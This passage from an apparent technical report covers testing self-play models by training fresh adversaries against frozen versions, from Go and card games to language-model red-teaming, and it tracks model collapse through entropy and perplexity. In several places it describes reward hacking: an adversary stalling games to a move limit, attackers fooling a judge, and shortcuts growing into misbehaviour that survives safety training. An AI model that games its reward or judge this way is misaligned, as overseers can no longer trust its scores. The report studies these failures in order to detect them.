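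The search's success can depend on the starting model. An adversary that began as a copy of KataGo made no progress against KataGo in 50 million training steps. Progress can also come suddenly, as when the original cyclic adversary improved little for a few hundred GPU-days before it found a strategy that worked.

A useful test report would therefore include:

- **The training budget**, both in absolute terms and relative to the model's own training. The separately trained adversary cost 5% as much as the final program, but about a fifth as much as the defence had added to that program's cost.
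- **The starting models**. For a language model, these should include a model without attack training, a copy of the model under test, and the strongest attacker from the original run.
- **The budget for each move or answer**, for both sides, along with the tested model's settings. Tseng and colleagues saw large differences between training and test win rates when KataGo's settings differed.
- **The stopping rule and every failed attempt**, with its training curve, so that readers can tell a plateau from a run that simply ended early.

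The new opponent can hack its own reward too. One of Tseng and colleagues' adversaries learned to drag games out until they reached a move limit, where an automatic count of the unfinished board decided the winner. At one point, 59% of its training games ended this way. The researchers stopped this by counting such games as heavy losses.

### Newer tests

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network. In a test based on 24 games from Wang and colleagues, this reduced the cyclic adversary's success rate from 70% to 24%. However, they used the existing adversary instead of training a new one. KataGo had also become almost immune to existing adversaries before new ones beat it, so this result is weak evidence of how the network would do against an opponent trained to beat it.

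Self-play can't be the whole explanation for the weakness, because both of Ju and colleagues' networks in the test that gave the 70% figure had learned from human games. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play may cause the weakness, because a program that only plays copies of itself explores too little.

Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, tested programs for the card game Legends of Code and Magic. ByteRL, the champion program, chooses its moves without search, while Rubin's program plans whole turns against sampled guesses about the opponent's hidden cards. The two were evenly matched in one comparison, with Rubin's program winning 50.5% of games, but new attackers trained for 250 iterations against frozen versions won 90.1% of games against ByteRL and 61.9% against Rubin's program.

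This is a clear example of how little a direct match shows about exploitability, though Rubin's program used different settings in the matches and the attacks, and each version faced only one attack run. The 90.1% is an average of the last five measurements. The attacker peaked at 97.0%, but the highest of many noisy measurements is usually partly due to luck, so a tester who picks the best saved attacker should measure it again in new games.

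### What carries over to language models

The basic procedure is still to freeze the model, train new attackers against it, block the attacks they find, and repeat. In the Self-RedTeam experiments, an attacker trained against a fixed defender relied on one tactic in most of its prompts, so one attack run will probably find only one weakness.

Scoring a language-model test is harder than scoring a game of Go, where the rules determine who won. The test usually needs a judge, and the attacker may win by fooling it. For example, if the judge that favours padding also scored the test, a model that pads every answer would pass. The test therefore needs a different judge, and people should check a random sample of the attacker's wins. If the judge counts 40% of attacks as successful but people confirm only 70 of 100 sampled successes, the estimated success rate is about 28%.

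Defending a Go program is in some ways easier than defending a language model. A Go player has a limited choice of legal moves, while an attacker can send a language model almost any text. A perfect Go player would also be good against both ordinary and strange opponents, so in principle a program doesn't have to get worse against one to get better against the other. In a language model, safety and usefulness can conflict, so the tester also has to measure how often the model refuses harmless requests.

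More computation per answer may not make a model more resistant to attack. Additional search made the Go program KataGo harder to beat, but in Self-RedTeam's tests with Llama, more attacks succeeded when the model reasoned privately, although it also became more useful. A tester should measure the effect for each model instead of assuming that the result from Go applies.

The new opponent's task is less obvious when no attacker is involved. For a model trained to solve generated problems, a new proposer could look for valid problems that the frozen solver gets wrong, with answers checked against ground truth. But every solver fails on some very hard problems. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for mistakes that a person of ordinary skill would avoid. By that standard, a tester could count only the problems that such people, or other models of similar ability, solve easily.

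### Falling variety as an early warning

Training a new opponent takes a lot of compute, so developers also need measurements that need less and can be made during a run. *Silent Collapse* (Zhang, 2026) looked for signs that appear before ordinary test scores get worse. It studied models trained on their own outputs, not on games against opponents, so it is only indirect evidence about self-play.

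In five runs, a small language model was trained repeatedly on simple stories, with a growing share of the text coming from the previous generation of the model. Zhang measured the entropy of the model's predictions on a fixed set of 2,000 prompts. The warning sign was usually a fall to less than half the initial entropy. A run had visibly collapsed if its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, passed five times its best value and did not recover. The warning came before visible collapse in all five runs, by a median of two generations.

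Zhang also trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, on its own text. One version trained with 10% real text mixed in:

| Generation | Entropy, no added real text | Perplexity, no added real text | Entropy, 10% real text | Perplexity, 10% real text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 | 1.71 | 34.0 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
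| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

Without added real text, perplexity improved over the first two generations while entropy was already falling. An alarm set at half the initial entropy would not have sounded until generation 4, when perplexity had already doubled in a single generation. With 10% real text, the same alarm would have sounded at generation 2, although that run never collapsed. Falling entropy therefore justifies inspecting a run but not stopping it automatically.

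The signal is even more ambiguous in self-play, because a solver that has learned the right answer also repeats it. Suppose the solver's most common answer rises from 60% to 95% of its samples. If accuracy on a fixed set of questions also rose, the solver has probably learned something. If accuracy stayed flat or fell, the solver may be settling on its own errors.

### Drift and the cost of waiting

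A fixed reference set also helps separate changes in the model from changes in the tasks. Zhang averaged the model's internal representations over the fixed prompts and measured how far the average moved from one generation to the next. The movements became smaller before collapse. A developer watching only for sudden jumps would have missed this, and could have mistaken the smaller movements for training settling down. Self-play models can also drift far in small steps, as SPPO's answers did when they grew longer. It is therefore worth comparing each version with both its predecessor and the starting model.

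Delaying a repair can make it harder. Zhang took saved versions from one run and tried to restore each with a small amount of training in which only 0.5% of the data was real. Perplexity after this repair was 63.9 for the version from generation 2, 57.3 for generation 4, 92.0 for generation 6 and 123.9 for generation 8. With 10% real data and four times as many steps, perplexity for all four returned to between 37 and 41. This is only one run, but it favours keeping early versions and going back to one promptly.

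Reward hacking is another reason to return to a version from before the problem appeared. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes evidence that shortcuts learned on one task can develop into broader misbehaviour that survives later safety training, so going back is safer than trying to train the misbehaviour away.

Zhang also built a controller that reduced the share of model-written text when entropy fell. It prevented collapse in all five runs, but so did a constant share of 27%, which gave slightly better perplexity (10.9 against 11.9). Zhang chose that share after seeing the controller's average, so a developer wouldn't know it in advance. Still, the result suggests that limiting the share of model-written text matters more than adjusting it in response to entropy.

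### When an average hides a failing task

An average over many tests can stay steady while one skill disappears, as happened in *Survive or Collapse* when the gate let too many invalid programs through. For example, if nine scores rise by 2 points each and the tenth falls by 18, the average doesn't change.

A developer should look at each score separately, but some scores will fall by chance. With ten independent tests and no real change, at least one score will fall by two standard errors or more about 21% of the time. Repeating the test with new questions usually shows whether the drop was real.

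### Accepting or rejecting a run

The developer should set the limits before training starts, because relaxing them is tempting once an expensive run has produced a high score. Depending on the failure, the developer should end the run, return to an earlier version of the model, or reject the finished model.

| Failure | Visible sign | Outside check | When to stop or roll back |
|---|---|---|---|
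| The judge accepts bad answers | Training score rises, often with answer length | Hidden answer key or blind human grading | Stop if the judge–truth gap widens twice in a row |
| The players circle | The newest version beats only recent ones | Win-rate table that includes the starting model | Roll back if an older version clearly wins |
| The model has an exploitable weakness | Often none | New opponents from several starting models | Reject if a cheap opponent wins reliably |
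| Tasks become invalid | The solver's answers split on more questions | Validity labels on a random sample | Stop if the valid share falls twice in a row |
| Tasks become repetitive | Reward stays high while held-out scores stall | Count of exercise types in a sample | Stop if new tasks no longer raise held-out scores |
| Outputs lose variety | Samples agree more often | Accuracy on a fixed reference set | Roll back if agreement rises and accuracy falls |
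| The defender refuses too much | Nearly every attack fails | Harmless prompts built like attacks | Reject if too few get a useful answer |
| One skill disappears | The overall average stays steady | Separate scores for each task | Roll back if a retest confirms the fall |
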